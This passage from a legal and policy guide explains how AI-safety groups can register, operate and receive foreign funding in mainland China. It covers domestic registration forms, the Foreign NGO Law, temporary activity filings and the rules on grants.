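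### The stalled promise of direct registration

The ministry's unadopted 2018 draft would have let four categories of group register without a sponsor. China Development Brief's *The new draft on the registration of social organisations* (2018) lists them:

- trade associations and chambers of commerce
- groups engaged in research or exchange in natural science, engineering and technology
- charities in listed fields such as poverty, disability, disaster relief and education
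- groups providing services to urban and rural communities

An alignment laboratory could have argued that it belonged in the science category. A group that wrote AI policy would have had a much weaker claim, and the listed charitable fields did not include preventing catastrophe. An organisation that did both technical and policy work might still have needed a sponsor.

The draft would also have raised the minimum funds for a provincial foundation to 8 million yuan and required a national social service organisation to have 10 million. Every group would have had to establish a Party organisation, which the three older regulations did not require.

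The ministry has left the draft off its legislative agenda every year since 2024. The June 2026 agenda lists only a revision of the association regulations, so ICNL thinks the ministry may have returned to an older plan to revise the rules for each form of organisation separately. ICNL also suspects that the draft lost favour as political priorities moved toward tighter supervision. Founders therefore have no national right to register directly and do not know when they might get one.

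Some places still allow direct registration. Shanghai has its own provisions for it, and Beijing's model charter for associations includes instructions for those with no supervising unit. However, officials decide case by case. In 2016 the central leadership called for "prudently moving forward with direct registration" and let civil affairs bureaus consult other departments or outside experts about each applicant (*Part 5/10 Translation of Major New Policy Document on Reform*, 2016). A member of a team that assessed applicants for a provincial bureau said in an interview that officials sometimes reject them out of caution (*Cultivate Aridity*). This is only one interview, but a bureau has a reason to be cautious, since it would be the only agency to blame if something went wrong.

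### Companies and "social enterprises"

Many founders who could not find a sponsor registered a company instead. In 2006 Yu Keping estimated that 2 to 2.7 million groups had either registered as businesses or not registered at all, and he called this conservative. Nobody has a reliable current figure.

A company needs no sponsor and no members, and registration usually takes days. Its owners choose the managers and decide what to research. It may sell services to AI developers and, like non-profits, bid for government contracts. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 gives private businesses the same legal status as other enterprises, but it also places the development of the private economy under the Party's leadership.

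Founders who register as a company give up most of the benefits of being a non-profit. A company pays tax as a business, cannot raise charitable donations from the public and cannot receive grants from foreign non-profits. It also needs customers, who may not want to pay for the research its founders think most important. A safety company that depends on contracts from AI developers would find it harder to publish bad news about them.

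The company must also keep to its registered business scope. Former Yirenping staff were suspected of "illegal business operations", which shows how officials can use commercial law against a group whose advocacy they dislike. A company that ran events under a name containing *xuehui* or *yanjiuhui* could also look like an unregistered association. Both words mean a learned or research society, and according to Shanghai's model charter for associations, academic associations usually use them in their names.

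"Social enterprise" is not a separate legal category in Chinese national law. A social enterprise pursues a social purpose through business, and in China it is usually an ordinary company. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, describes itself as a social enterprise. Some cities certify social enterprises, and ChinaFile noted in 2018 that Beijing had issued guidelines on the requirements and available support. Certification may improve a company's reputation or bring local help, but it does not make the company a non-profit or give it a non-profit's right to receive donations.

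### Working inside a university or learned society

A centre inside a university can avoid registration because the association regulations exempt bodies that an institution approves and that operate within it. The university employs the staff, holds the money and signs the contracts. The centre is not a separate legal entity, so the university can close it by an internal decision and would normally keep its equipment, data and name.

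The exemption covers work inside the host. It would not obviously protect a network that used one professor's centre to recruit members in several cities. It also does not cover an outside group that borrows a university's name (*guakao*, or "attachment"). The 2021 notice expressly forbids public institutions to accept such groups as branches or affiliates. A centre would be safe only if the university created it through its own procedures and supervised it in practice.

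Founders can also propose a committee within an existing learned society. The committee needs no separate legal status, but the parent society is responsible for its conduct. Loeb & Loeb's *New Rules on Branch and Representative Offices of Social Organizations* (2026) lists conduct that the society must stop or correct, including work outside the committee's authorised scope, unauthorised donations and bank accounts, and collaboration with unlawful groups. A cautious society would probably want to approve each workshop and each source of funding.

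### What happens to groups that do not register

The ministry issued interim measures on unregistered groups in April 2000. China Development Brief's *Provisional Measures on Banning Illegal NGOs* (2020) records that the ministry justified them as necessary for social stability and national security, and that they allowed registration authorities to investigate a group, ban it and confiscate its illegal property. In 2010 the scholar Deng Guosheng described the lax enforcement of those years as "no recognition, no banning, no intervention".

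The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *Measures for the Dissolution of Illegal Social Organizations* (2025), which replaced the interim measures on 1 May 2025, applies to unregistered groups that operate in the name of an association, foundation or social service organisation, including those that have lost their registration. It also covers an association that goes beyond preparatory work before its registration is complete, so founders awaiting approval may not launch a fellowship or public lecture series in its name. The rules exempt small neighbourhood groups managed by a local government office, and bodies that the law excuses from registering.

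Investigators may enter a suspected group's premises, copy its accounts and meeting minutes, and preserve its electronic data, according to *Measures to Ban Illegal Social Organizations Issued* (Luo, 2025). A group that has done little harm may avoid a formal ban if it disbands promptly when officials ask it to. An informal reading group with no name, bank account or public programme does not clearly meet the definition of an illegal social organisation, but it comes closer as it acquires a logo, a membership list and a series of public events.

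Earlier campaigns had mostly involved civil affairs offices and the police. The joint notice of March 2021 had more force because, as *Cultivate Aridity* points out, its signatories included the Party's discipline and personnel departments, which can press officials to comply. The notice cut off illegal groups' access to venues, banks and publicity, barred Party officials from joining their activities, and told companies and public institutions to have no connection with them. Xinhua's *China to crack down harder on illegal social organizations* (2021) adds that the circular asked internet companies to verify users' identities more strictly. The ministry also threatened to lower the official rating of any national organisation that colluded with an illegal group and to withdraw its tax benefits. A registered charity that lent its meeting room to an unregistered AI-safety club would therefore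 risk its own income.

The ministry's published figures do not measure how well this worked. Officials handled 1,066 cases in 2024 (Cheng 2025, *Registration mandatory for social organizations*). In 2025, they banned some groups and another 660 dissolved, some after persuasion by officials. These totals are far below the 2018 campaign's, but *Cultivate Aridity* predicted that groups cut off from venues and banks might disappear quietly, and such groups may never become cases.

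### Party building

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work together. Under Shanghai's model charter, an association with fewer than three can join a shared branch, name one member as a liaison, or accept an instructor sent by a higher Party body. A group with no Party members on its staff is therefore not exempt from Party work.

A Party branch holds meetings, studies official policy and manages its members. It can also take part in running the organisation. Under Shanghai's model charter for charitable associations, the association invites the head of its Party organisation to join or observe management meetings, and the Party organisation gives its opinion on major decisions, large expenditures, large donations and foreign-related activities. An AI-safety group might need that opinion before it accepted a large donation or signed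 an agreement with a laboratory abroad. Although the charter describes these as opinions, a director who ignored one would be taking a risk.

Since January 2026, the ministry's new inspection rules have required registered associations to submit a report on their Party work with their annual inspection paperwork. The inspection covers their activities, changes of leader, and sources and use of money. If a group refuses inspection, officials can warn it, suspend its activities or, in serious cases, cancel its registration, according to Guizhou province's guide to the 2026 inspections.

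The Pearl River Delta interviews suggest that Party building has reached grassroots groups unevenly. A new AI organisation in Beijing, with graduate staff and a politically important subject, should expect closer attention. Forming a company or joining a university does not avoid Party building, because China's Company Law requires companies to support Party organisations that form inside them, and Party committees lead public universities.

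### Five researchers in Beijing

Suppose five Chinese AI researchers want to test models for dangerous capabilities, publish their methods and teach a short course. They have 300,000 yuan and no foreign funding, and one of them holds a university post. The comparison below is an estimate based on the national rules. It uses Shanghai's capital requirement as a guide to what a Beijing social service organisation might need.

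| Form | Time | Money needed to start | Control | Access to funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Open-ended search for a sponsor, then up to 60 days | 30,000 yuan | Shared with at least 45 other members and the sponsor | Dues, donations, service contracts |
| Social service organisation | Open-ended search for a sponsor, then up to 60 days | About 100,000 yuan | Their board, under the sponsor's supervision | Donations, fees, service contracts |
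| Foundation | Open-ended search for a sponsor, then up to 60 days | At least 2 million yuan | A board, under the sponsor's supervision | Donations and investment income |
| Company | Days or weeks | Little, apart from rent and salaries | The five owners | Sales and private investment |
| University centre | Weeks or months, depending on the university | Little or none | The university | Research grants and university money |

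They can rule out a foundation because they have less than a sixth of the minimum funds. They could afford an association, but it would suit them poorly because they would have to recruit 45 more members, who could then outvote them. The 60-day limit in the State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998) helps them little because it starts only when the application is complete, which requires a sponsor's approval.

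A social service organisation matches their work best. They could run it themselves, charge for courses and accept donations, as long as nobody took a share of the surplus. This would be a good choice if a city science agency agreed to sponsor them, but they would still have to wait to compete on equal terms for public money. Under the ministry's rating rules of March 2026, a group can apply for an official rating only after two years of registration, and the government encourages agencies to buy services from groups rated 3A or above on its five-level scale.

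Without a sponsor, they would have to choose between a university centre and a company. The centre suits the research better. It could apply for national science grants, which the government pays through approved host institutions, and it could recruit students and use the university's computers. However, the university might object to a paper that embarrassed a Chinese AI company, especially one that funded another of the university's laboratories. If they formed a company, the five owners could decide what to publish, but they would need paying customers almost immediately, because 300,000 yuan would not pay five researchers in Beijing for long.

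A reasonable plan is to begin with the university centre and look for a sponsor while the research builds a reputation. If the university refuses, they could start a company that sells model testing and does unpaid research when it can afford to. Either way, they should not call themselves the "Beijing AI Safety Society" or recruit members before an association of that name has registered. Before the first grant or contract arrives, they should agree in writing who owns the test data and who may publish the results, because the university or a customer may otherwise claim both.

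## Working in China as a foreign non-profit

A non-profit from outside mainland China cannot register as any of the three kinds of social organisation. One draft of the Foreign NGO Law had a chapter on foreign groups setting up foundations or private non-profits in the mainland. Lawmakers deleted the chapter because the law let foreign groups work there only through a representative office or a temporary activity. The few foreign-founded bodies that already held a civil affairs registration could keep it, according to the *Gazette of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2016), which prints the official explanation of each draft.

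A foreign group may have to file with the police even for a two-day workshop. Article 9 bars a group that has neither registered nor filed from paying someone else to work in the mainland on its behalf.

### Whom the law covers

The law applies to foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit, non-governmental organisations established outside the mainland. A charity that mainland researchers set up in Hong Kong is therefore foreign, even if all its staff are Chinese citizens. Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan differ from other foreign groups mainly in the paperwork they need. A Hong Kong group needs a notary whom the mainland recognises, and a Taiwanese group can use a local one. According to ChinaFile's 2019 guidance, a group from anywhere else needs a notary at home, confirmation from its own authorities and authentication by a Chinese embassy or consulate. China joined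 the Apostille Convention in November 2023, which replaces embassy authentication with a single certificate for most member countries, so applicants should ask the police which one they now require.

The law names think tanks because several lawmakers, government departments and members of the public complained that an earlier definition was too broad. The drafters responded by listing examples, but they kept the catch-all "other" organisations. An institute that writes about AI policy is now one of the organisations the law most clearly covers. It is unclear whether the law covers social enterprises or bodies affiliated with the United Nations.

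Some foreign groups have tried to work through a consulting company they own in China. Schaub and Guo (2021), in *China Crackdown on Non-Registered NGOs*, say this does not comply with the law, which forbids a foreign group without an office or a filing to act covertly through another entity. The two lawyers reported that police had recently visited the offices of several international organisations and urged them to register. Many of these organisations were foundations, trade associations and membership bodies with no political programme.

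An official directory divides the law's permitted fields into types of project and lists the bodies that may sponsor a foreign group in each field. The national version had 8 fields, 65 sub-fields and 237 types of project when the police ministry updated it, according to China Development Brief's *List of fields of activity and supervisory units for overseas NGOs* (2019). Provinces publish their own versions, and the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau reissued Beijing's in October 2024. An AI-safety group should start with the local directory, because if its work matches no listed project, officials have an easy reason to send it elsewhere.

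### Why the police run the system

In 2014 China's new National Security Commission, a Party body, told the Ministry of Public Security to develop a system for controlling foreign non-profits, according to Sidel's *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China*. Yang Huanning, a vice-minister of public security, presented the first draft of the law to the legislature that December. In the speech, Yang said foreign groups had played a positive part in Chinese public welfare and their activities were growing, and gave no example of a group that had done harm. The Party leadership had called for closer management of these groups, and Yang said the law would regulate their work, protect their lawful rights and promote cooperation.

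Schaub and Guo say that the government treats the law as national security legislation, which in their view partly explains why the police enforce it. *The Foreign NGOs Management Law* argues that putting the police in charge, rather than the civil affairs ministry, shows that the authorities see foreign groups as a potential threat to stability. It also doubted in 2016 that the police could manage a kind of organisation they had never dealt with. The police have since built that capacity, and by 2021, Sidel writes, some parts of China had police offices for foreign non-profits down to the level of rural counties and urban districts.

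According to GIGA, a German institute for area studies, the law's defenders say it improves service and transparency and finally gives foreign groups legal security. They have a point that foreign groups lacked this security before 2017. Very few were registered, and most worked without clear legal status, so officials could stop their work at any time.

The drafting record supports both accounts. Lawmakers removed the five-year limit on each office's registration, the limit of one office per group, and the 50% cap on foreign staff in each office. They also restricted the police's investigative powers to suspected breaches. But they added the "unwelcome list" and powers to summon an office's leaders for questioning and to stop a temporary activity after it has been filed. Sidel calls the article on academic exchanges the only significant amendment, which understates the other concessions.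 Another late change replaced a police permit with a filing, which greatly helps a group that wants to run one small event.

### Opening a representative office

A foreign group can apply for an office if it has existed and done substantive work abroad for at least two years, can bear legal liability on its own, and has a charter that states purposes that benefit the public. In November 2018 a Beijing police official told foreign groups that "lots" of applicants had met every other requirement, including finding a willing supervising unit, but had no public benefit purpose in their charter. An AI-safety group whose charter mentions only "research on advanced AI" would do well to amend it before paying for notarised translations.

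The group must then find a supervising unit, usually from the official directory. Candidates include ministries and bodies close to the government, such as the China Association for Science and Technology, which seems a good fit for technical AI-safety work. The law sets no deadline for a unit to reply and no standard for its decision, and one source told ChinaFile that groups cannot appeal against a refusal. Several groups found that former partners stopped answering them. Groups that succeeded often credited a long partnership with their eventual supervising unit, and in some cases the police helped to reassure a nervous unit.

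Late in the drafting, lawmakers gave supervising units another reason for caution by making them, as well as their staff, legally liable if they fail in their duties toward foreign groups. Lawmakers made the change because some members of the Standing Committee wanted to make sure that officials did their jobs.

Once a unit agrees, the group has 30 days to apply to the provincial police, who have 60 days to decide and may consult experts. The law thus allows about three months for these two steps. Schaub and Guo reported in 2021 that registration took 6 to 12 months in their experience, because the 60 days don't include discussions with the police, notarising documents and other preparation. Their estimate comes from groups that completed the process, and some never do. ChinaFile describes groups that submitted a full application and then heard nothing for months, which they could take as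 a tacit "no".

The Guangdong Public Security Department's *Guide for the Registration of Representative Offices and Submitting Documents* (2023) gives the official procedure in English. English versions of the law can be out of date. The version on the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's website still requires accountants with Chinese qualifications, a condition the legislature dropped in November 2017. A translation updated in March 2026 by the Japan External Trade Organization, a Japanese government agency, lists no later amendment.

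A registered office is not a separate legal person, so its parent organisation is legally responsible for everything it does. The office must have a chief representative and one to three other representatives, none with a criminal record. It must keep its books under Chinese accounting rules and have a mainland firm audit them. It must also hire Chinese staff through an approved agency and collect an official receipt for every payment, however small.

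By 31 December each year the office sends its supervising unit a plan of the next year's projects and spending, and it files the plan with the police within ten days of approval. It also sends a public report on the past year to the unit by 31 January and to the police by 31 March, for an annual inspection. In Beijing, each registered group has a police officer who advises it on how to break large projects into smaller ones. If an AI-safety office wanted to test an unexpected new model in July, it would have to tell the police that its plan had changed.

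The office may work only in the provinces listed on its certificate. Many groups with an office in one province have tried to file a temporary activity in another, and the Beijing official said the police returned those filings. To work there, a group must extend its registered area or open another office.

### Filing a temporary activity

A foreign group without an office in China can carry out a project of up to one year with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a government body, a people's organisation such as the All-China Women's Federation, a public institution or a registered social organisation. Companies and individuals do not qualify. A university could therefore be the partner for a safety workshop, but a Chinese AI developer could not, nor could a domestic AI-safety group that registered as a company because it could not find a sponsor.

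The partner files the paperwork, and some police offices prefer not to deal with the foreign group. At least 15 days before the activity starts, the partner submits proof that the foreign group legally exists, a written agreement, a description of the project, evidence of the budget and its sources, and the approval of its own superiors. Project money must go through the partner's bank account. Both sides report on the activity and the spending within 30 days after the activity ends.

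The police check the documents and can halt an activity that they believe breaches Article 5, which includes the ban on political activity. The Beijing official said that many refusals were for missing the 15-day deadline, which the police can shorten only in emergencies such as disaster relief.

One foreign group told ChinaFile that compiling and translating the documents took several weeks and cost more than $1,000 in fees. Later filings can be easier, because Beijing asks for the original proof of legal status only once a year. A group may file again when the year runs out, and by early 2019 a fair number had continued longer programmes this way. The Beijing official confirmed that a partnership agreement could run for three to five years, with a new filing each year.

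Schaub and Guo found partners easier to secure than supervising units, though many were still reluctant because of the extra work and political concerns. They also noted that an office better protects a group's intellectual property, tax position and staff. Morgan Lewis recommends temporary activities as a fairly low-risk way to build a record with a possible supervising unit before applying for an office.

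A foreign group's involvement can count as a temporary activity even if the group pays for nothing. Officials told ChinaFile that they may also consider whether the group will publicise the event or its results, and whether the foreign participants are acting in the group's name. A researcher who speaks at a Chinese university in a personal capacity is in a much safer position than one who speaks under the charity's logo.

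### The provision on academic exchange

Under Article 53, other state regulations govern academic exchanges between Chinese and foreign schools, hospitals, natural-science and engineering research institutes, and academic organisations. The foreign organisations normally need neither an office nor a police filing for these exchanges. Lawmakers added the article in 2016 after members of the Standing Committee, government departments and the public asked them not to interfere with ordinary academic exchange. They also said that the law does not apply to Chinese experts who take posts in foreign scientific organisations or attend their events.

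The provision's scope was unclear from the start, and Hogan Lovells' *China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* warned in 2016 that it might confuse the institutions it was meant for. ChinaFile reads it as covering only cooperation between bodies of the same type, so a foreign university that works with a Chinese charity would have to make a filing. The Chinese wording is also ambiguous, because "natural-science and engineering" may describe only the research institutes, or it may describe the academic organisations too. If it describes both, a foreign learned society for philosophy or public policy would have no protection.

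Sidel argues that the police have since reduced the provision "to almost nothing". In 2018 and 2019 the ministry held meetings and training sessions to bring universities into the foreign NGO system, and universities then wrote strict rules of their own, with separate reviews by Party, academic and security offices. As a result, Sidel says, scholars face two systems of control, although the law had promised them a separate one. Sidel was writing in 2021, when pandemic restrictions had also stopped most travel.

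Peking University's *Measures for the Filing of Cooperative Activities with Overseas NGOs*, adopted in November 2020, still treat overseas schools and natural-science and engineering bodies separately, and exempt them from the university's filing procedure. But other regulations govern exchanges with these bodies, and a professor who hosts an exchange may still need several signatures.

Whether an AI-safety laboratory can rely on Article 53 depends on its structure. A laboratory inside a foreign university that does joint alignment research with a Chinese computer science department has a strong case. An independent non-profit with its own researchers, published experiments and a charter devoted to engineering research has a reasonable case, though no published decision confirms it. A policy institute or grant-maker has almost no case, because the law names think tanks and foundations among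 the groups it covers. Many AI-safety organisations do both technical and policy work, and an official who sees the policy page on their website might class them as think tanks. Such a group should ask its Chinese host to get the police's view in writing before relying on Article 53. Filing unnecessarily would delay a laboratory by a few weeks, but wrongly skipping the filing would break the law.

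### Who has got in

China had 728 registered foreign non-profit offices in March 2026. Foreign groups opened 62 in 2025, the most in five years, including 15 in Shanghai, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Sinica Podcast (2025) reported a higher total of 779 offices by January 2025, along with more than 6,600 temporary filings. The two totals probably differ because the podcast counted every office ever registered and the law firm counted only those still open. If so, more than 100 offices have closed since 2017.

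Temporary activities seem to have become more common. *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (Batke, 2022) reports 4,257 filings between January 2017 and June 2022, or nearly 800 a year. The podcast's total implies more than 900 a year from then until January 2025. Neither figure shows how many groups were involved, because one group may file many times.

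Business groups have done best. ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) reported that trade and industry associations made up nearly 80 per cent of the offices registered in 2021. According to Sidel, they made up about half of the offices set up in the law's first five years. About half of temporary activities had some connection with education, and Hong Kong groups started about half of all activities. Just over half of the offices were in Beijing or Shanghai. Sidel found that very few projects were still possible on legal reform, women's rights or LGBT rights, and that a number of groups active before Xi Jinping took power had left or sharply cut back their work.

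These figures leave out groups that stayed away. The number of foreign non-profits in China probably peaked in the 2010s, at between 1,000 and 6,000, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People*. Only 734 organisations used either route in the law's first two years, GIGA reported, so the law may have driven many away. But the earlier range is too wide to show how many, and it includes unregistered groups. GIGA also found that the new system favoured large foundations over small grassroots groups, which would put a new AI-safety charity with four staff at a disadvantage.

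Results also vary from place to place. In *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, Holbig and Lang describe mixed effects and diverging responses among central and local officials. ChinaFile concluded that officials were deliberately given local discretion so they could limit which groups and subjects they admitted without Beijing having to write those limits into law. None of these counts lists AI safety as a separate field, and the large share of trade bodies is weak evidence of how a technical research group would fare.

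### Shanghai's offer to technology groups

Rules for Pudong, a large district in eastern Shanghai, took effect on 1 January 2025 and set up a government service that helps international economic organisations find a supervising unit. They also let foreign non-profits in economics and technology charge "reasonable fees" for non-profit activities once they have completed the necessary filing. This matters to a group that wants to run a paid training course, because national law forbids foreign non-profits from engaging in profit-making. The rules also promise grants and rent subsidies, but only in general terms.

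Lin-gang, a special economic area within Pudong, went further in January 2026. Its authorities may act as the supervising unit for technology groups and for economic groups outside finance and taxation. They help groups in other fields approach the right city department. Lin-gang also offers to refund half of certain costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events, and a group that is still setting up its office can claim for temporary activities. It also offers simpler currency transfers, help with housing and residence permits, and access to the international internet for research. That internet access would be very useful to an AI laboratory whose staff read foreign papers and code every day.

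Morgan Lewis says that Pudong's service effectively removes the main obstacle to registration. That may prove true for a foreign standards body or engineering society, but an agency can still refuse to sponsor a group after an introduction, and there are no published results yet. Lin-gang's power to sponsor groups itself is more useful, because the authority that wants to attract them can also approve the sponsorship. The 15 offices that opened in Shanghai in 2025 do not show that the Pudong rules worked, since the city was already a popular location.

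The national law still applies in full. The police register the office and inspect it every year, the parent organisation must have worked abroad for two years, and the office may not engage in political activity or recruit members. An office in Lin-gang may work only in the area on its certificate, so an organisation that mainly wants to meet researchers in Beijing should first ask whether a Lin-gang sponsor can support work there. The law firm's account also doesn't define "technology". Research on testing methods would probably fit, but a group planning a programme on international AI treaties might have to look for a sponsor through the ordinary process.

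Beijing has also been competing to attract international organisations. In 2023 it introduced subsidies and opened a headquarters district for international science and technology organisations, according to the Beijing Yearbook (2024). The city counted 117 registered international organisations by then. Newcomers included an international alliance for intelligent manufacturing, which suggests that officials mainly want groups that serve industrial policy.

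### A workshop in Beijing, then an office

Suppose a British charity, founded in 2022, does technical research on AI safety and also publishes policy papers. It wants to hold a workshop in Beijing on 22 and 23 April 2027 for 40 researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities. A computer science professor at Peking University has offered to host it, and the charity will pay. If the workshop goes well, the charity wants to open a permanent office in the city. Relying on Article 53 would be risky because of the charity's policy work, so it decides to file.

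The calendar below uses the legal deadlines and the university's rules. It assumes that a supervising unit agrees on 1 October 2027, which may be optimistic.

| Date | Step | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The charity and the professor agree a programme and budget, and the charity notarises its documents | The professor's department declines to host |
| January to March 2027 | The university reviews the plan | One office objects, or approvals stall over the Lunar New Year |
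| Mid-March | The university uploads the documents, and the police review them | The police return an incomplete file |
| 7 April | Last day to complete the filing | The filing is late |
| 22–23 April | The workshop | The police stop it, or the programme has changed without approval |
| 23 May | Last day to report to the police | The charity cannot account for its spending |
| From May | The charity looks for a supervising unit | Nobody agrees |
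| 1 October | A unit agrees | The charity's charter lacks a public benefit purpose |
| 31 October | Last day to apply to the police | A document is missing or wrongly notarised |
| 30 December | The police decision is due | The police refuse, or do not reply |

The university's review is the longest step in the workshop plan. The professor needs the agreement of the department, the science research office, the international office and, if money enters a university account, the finance office. Two university leaders must then sign. If the programme includes a session on AI regulation, the social science office may also have to approve it, so keeping the workshop technical could save the charity weeks. A student society could not easily take the professor's place, because the university's Communist Youth League committee reviews student societies' activities.

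The filing fixes the workshop's name, place and content. If a speaker cancels in April and the organisers replace the session with a panel on Chinese AI policy, the professor has to ask the police, through the university, to amend the filing. Foreign organisers may also need the police receipt to apply for short-term work permits, so it is worth finishing the filing well before 7 April.

The university's rules allow a simpler procedure if the charity accepts a smaller role. The university would have to organise and pay for the event, the two sides could not sign a project agreement, and nobody could publish the results in the charity's name. The professor would still need the internal signatures, but would notify the police at least ten days ahead instead of filing a temporary activity. This is worth considering for a charity that cares more about the discussion than about public credit.

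The charity is much less certain to get an office. Its search for a sponsor starts in May and has no end date, and its best evidence to show one will be a workshop that went smoothly and a report that arrived on time. While it waits, it can hold more workshops through new temporary filings. If the police approve the office on 30 December, its activity plan for 2028 could be due the next day, so the charity should draft the plan while the application is pending. Once the office is approved, the charity can no longer use temporary filings, and it could hold a workshop in Shanghai only if the office's registered area includes the city.

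## Paying for work in China with foreign money

Foreign money can lawfully fund a project in mainland China, but the police must first have a record of who is paying, who is receiving the money and what it is for. Article 9 of the Foreign NGO Law forbids a foreign non-profit from financing any organisation or individual to work in the mainland, openly or covertly, unless it has a representative office or has filed a temporary activity. Article 32 forbids organisations and people in the mainland from accepting such money or acting as the donor's agent. A grant made without an office or a filing can therefore put both donor and recipient in breach.

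Under Article 46, in the bilingual text published by ChinaFile, the police may stop the work, confiscate the money, warn the people responsible and, in serious cases, detain them for up to ten days. The Chinese side faces these penalties only if it knew that the donor had not registered or filed. This may protect a researcher misled by a donor, but the police publish offices and filings online, so a recipient would struggle to explain why it had not checked them. The donor can lose the right to work in China for five years, and the authorities can order its foreign staff to leave. During an investigation, the police may inspect the bank accounts of anyone involved and ask a court to freeze them.

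These risks fall more heavily on the recipient than on the funder. A five-year ban may hardly affect a foundation in California with no staff in China, but the police can act against the person there who accepted its grant.

### How lawful money reaches a project

A foreign non-profit with a representative office pays for its work through the bank account it has reported to the police. It lists the money it expects to give Chinese groups in its annual activity plan, according to ChinaFile's *Are foreign NGO donations to domestic Chinese organizations*. A foreign non-profit without an office needs an eligible Chinese partner to file a temporary activity, even if it only wants to donate.

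The rule on donations comes from guidance by Beijing Normal University's charity law centre, and that guidance has no legal force. The police ministry had issued no formal written guidance on the point when ChinaFile wrote about it. China Development Brief's *Practical Guide to the ONGO Law (Registration and Filing)*, an English version of the centre's 2017 guidance, also covers background donors. If one foreign group runs a project with a Chinese partner and a second foreign group gives money towards it, the partner must make a filing for the second group too. Passing a grant through a Hong Kong charity would not remove the need to file, because that charity is also foreign.

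Money for a temporary activity goes into the Chinese partner's bank account. The partner must keep separate accounts for it and, as ICNL's *FAQ* explains, may not mix it with funds for other work. The donor signs a statement of how much it is giving and for what. The partner also supplies a statement, even if it contributes nothing, according to a Beijing police official quoted in ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs*. If several donors share the cost, the largest one describes the whole arrangement, but each must explain where its own money came from.

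A donor can make a substantial grant by this route. By ICNL's count, about a third of the temporary activities filed between January and November 2017 lasted 11 or 12 months, and another third lasted less than a month. A three-year grant needs three filings, so a donor cannot safely promise funding for the second and third years without conditions.

Universities with the power to approve their own foreign cooperation, such as Tsinghua and Peking University, don't need the education ministry's permission for each project. But the exemption for academic exchange does not cover foundations, so a foundation's grant to a university laboratory still needs a police filing.

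Article 20 forbids foreign groups from attaching conditions that breach Chinese law. A donor whose standard contract requires grantees to publish everything, or to hand over all their data, may have to rewrite it.

Some provincial police have also applied the law to events outside China, according to ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024). They hold that a foreign foundation must register or file if it pays for a Chinese non-profit's staff to attend a conference abroad. ICNL does not know how many police forces take this view, so a foundation planning to pay for such travel should first have the Chinese group ask its local police.

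### Banks, accounts and terrorist financing

Foreign donations are also subject to China's currency controls. The main rules for donations come from a notice that the State Administration of Foreign Exchange issued in December 2009, and the Foreign NGO Law left them in place. The notice requires a Chinese company that receives a donation from a foreign non-profit to show its bank a notarised agreement stating the money's purpose. This paperwork covers only the currency rules and does not make the donation lawful under Article 9 of the Foreign NGO Law.

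Under Article 44 of the Foreign NGO Law, the People's Bank of China, the government's anti-money-laundering authority, also supervises the opening and use of bank accounts by foreign offices, their Chinese partners and anyone else in the mainland who takes foreign non-profit money. Since 1 May 2025, China's own non-profits have also come under the Administrative Measures on the Counter-Terrorism-Financing of Social Organizations, which ICNL lists among the main laws for the sector. Many countries have similar rules because the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, asks governments to stop terrorists from abusing charities. An AI-safety group has no obvious link with terrorism, but its bank now has one more reason to ask who a foreign donor is. The group should settle those questions with its bank before it signs a grant agreement.

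The finance ministry's revised accounting system for non-profits applies from 1 January 2026 and is the first full replacement of rules issued in 2004. China Briefing's *Key Accounting and Compliance Considerations for NGOs in China* (2025) attributes the revision partly to more varied donations and more foreign investment. Non-profit accounts in China distinguish restricted from unrestricted assets, so a grant for one project must be shown separately from general funds.

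Charitable associations and social service organisations that raise money from the public must also spend at least 70 per cent of their previous year's income and keep management costs to no more than 13 per cent of their spending. Groups with management costs below 200,000 yuan are exempt. A research charity spends most of its money on salaries, so it needs records of which staff worked on which project.

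The Charity Law requires charities to report cooperation with overseas individuals as well as organisations, and it does not define cooperation. A charity that took a lawful foreign grant would therefore report it to the police who received the filing and again to the civil affairs bureau.

### Companies, private donors, prizes and contracts

The Foreign NGO Law covers non-profit organisations, not foreign companies. *Questions & Answers on the Overseas NGO Law* (NGOs in China, 2016), a post published soon after the law was passed, concluded that a foreign drug company could probably train Chinese doctors' and patients' associations. According to the post, a business selling services in China might also fall outside the law, even if it had a social purpose.

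The rules for corporate foundations are less clear. According to an account reported by ChinaFile, police officials said at a 2016 question-and-answer session that such a foundation could not give directly to a Chinese group. It had to move the money abroad to a company, which would then fund the Chinese partner. The account is second-hand, the remarks were made before the law took effect, and the advice is hard to reconcile with Article 9's ban on covert funding.

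Lawyers have since read the ban strictly. Schaub and Guo rejected the use of consulting companies and also warned of possible Chinese tax liability. Morgan Lewis lists "indirect operations" among the critical prohibitions in its 2026 guide. On this reading, a payment from a company's account is still disguised funding if a foundation supplied the money for it.

An individual foreign donor is not an organisation, so a gift of their own money falls outside the wording of Article 9. That argument would be much weaker if a foundation had supplied the money or chosen the recipient. Ordinary currency rules would still apply to an individual's gift, and a Chinese charity might have to report it as cooperation with a foreign individual. Article 107 of the Criminal Law separately punishes any organisation or individual, Chinese or foreign, that funds crimes such as subversion or separatism.

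Prizes and open competitions can create a legal problem even for a foreign funder with no plans in China. *Granting Money to an Individual under the Foreign NGO Law* (Batke 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a small American arts charity that makes three grants a year to applicants of any nationality, without regard to where they live. If one winner is in the mainland and will carry out the project there, Article 9 appears to forbid the grant. Batke asked why an American charity should care about Chinese law in that case, and whether the police would distinguish between a foundation that sought out Chinese grantees and one that only received their applications. The text of the law makes no such distinction.

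A prize for finished work is easier to defend than a grant for new work, because Article 9 concerns money given to carry out activities, and an award for a paper published last year funds no new activity. This defence fails if the winner must spend the money on further research in China. No published decision confirms that Article 9 excludes prizes for finished work.

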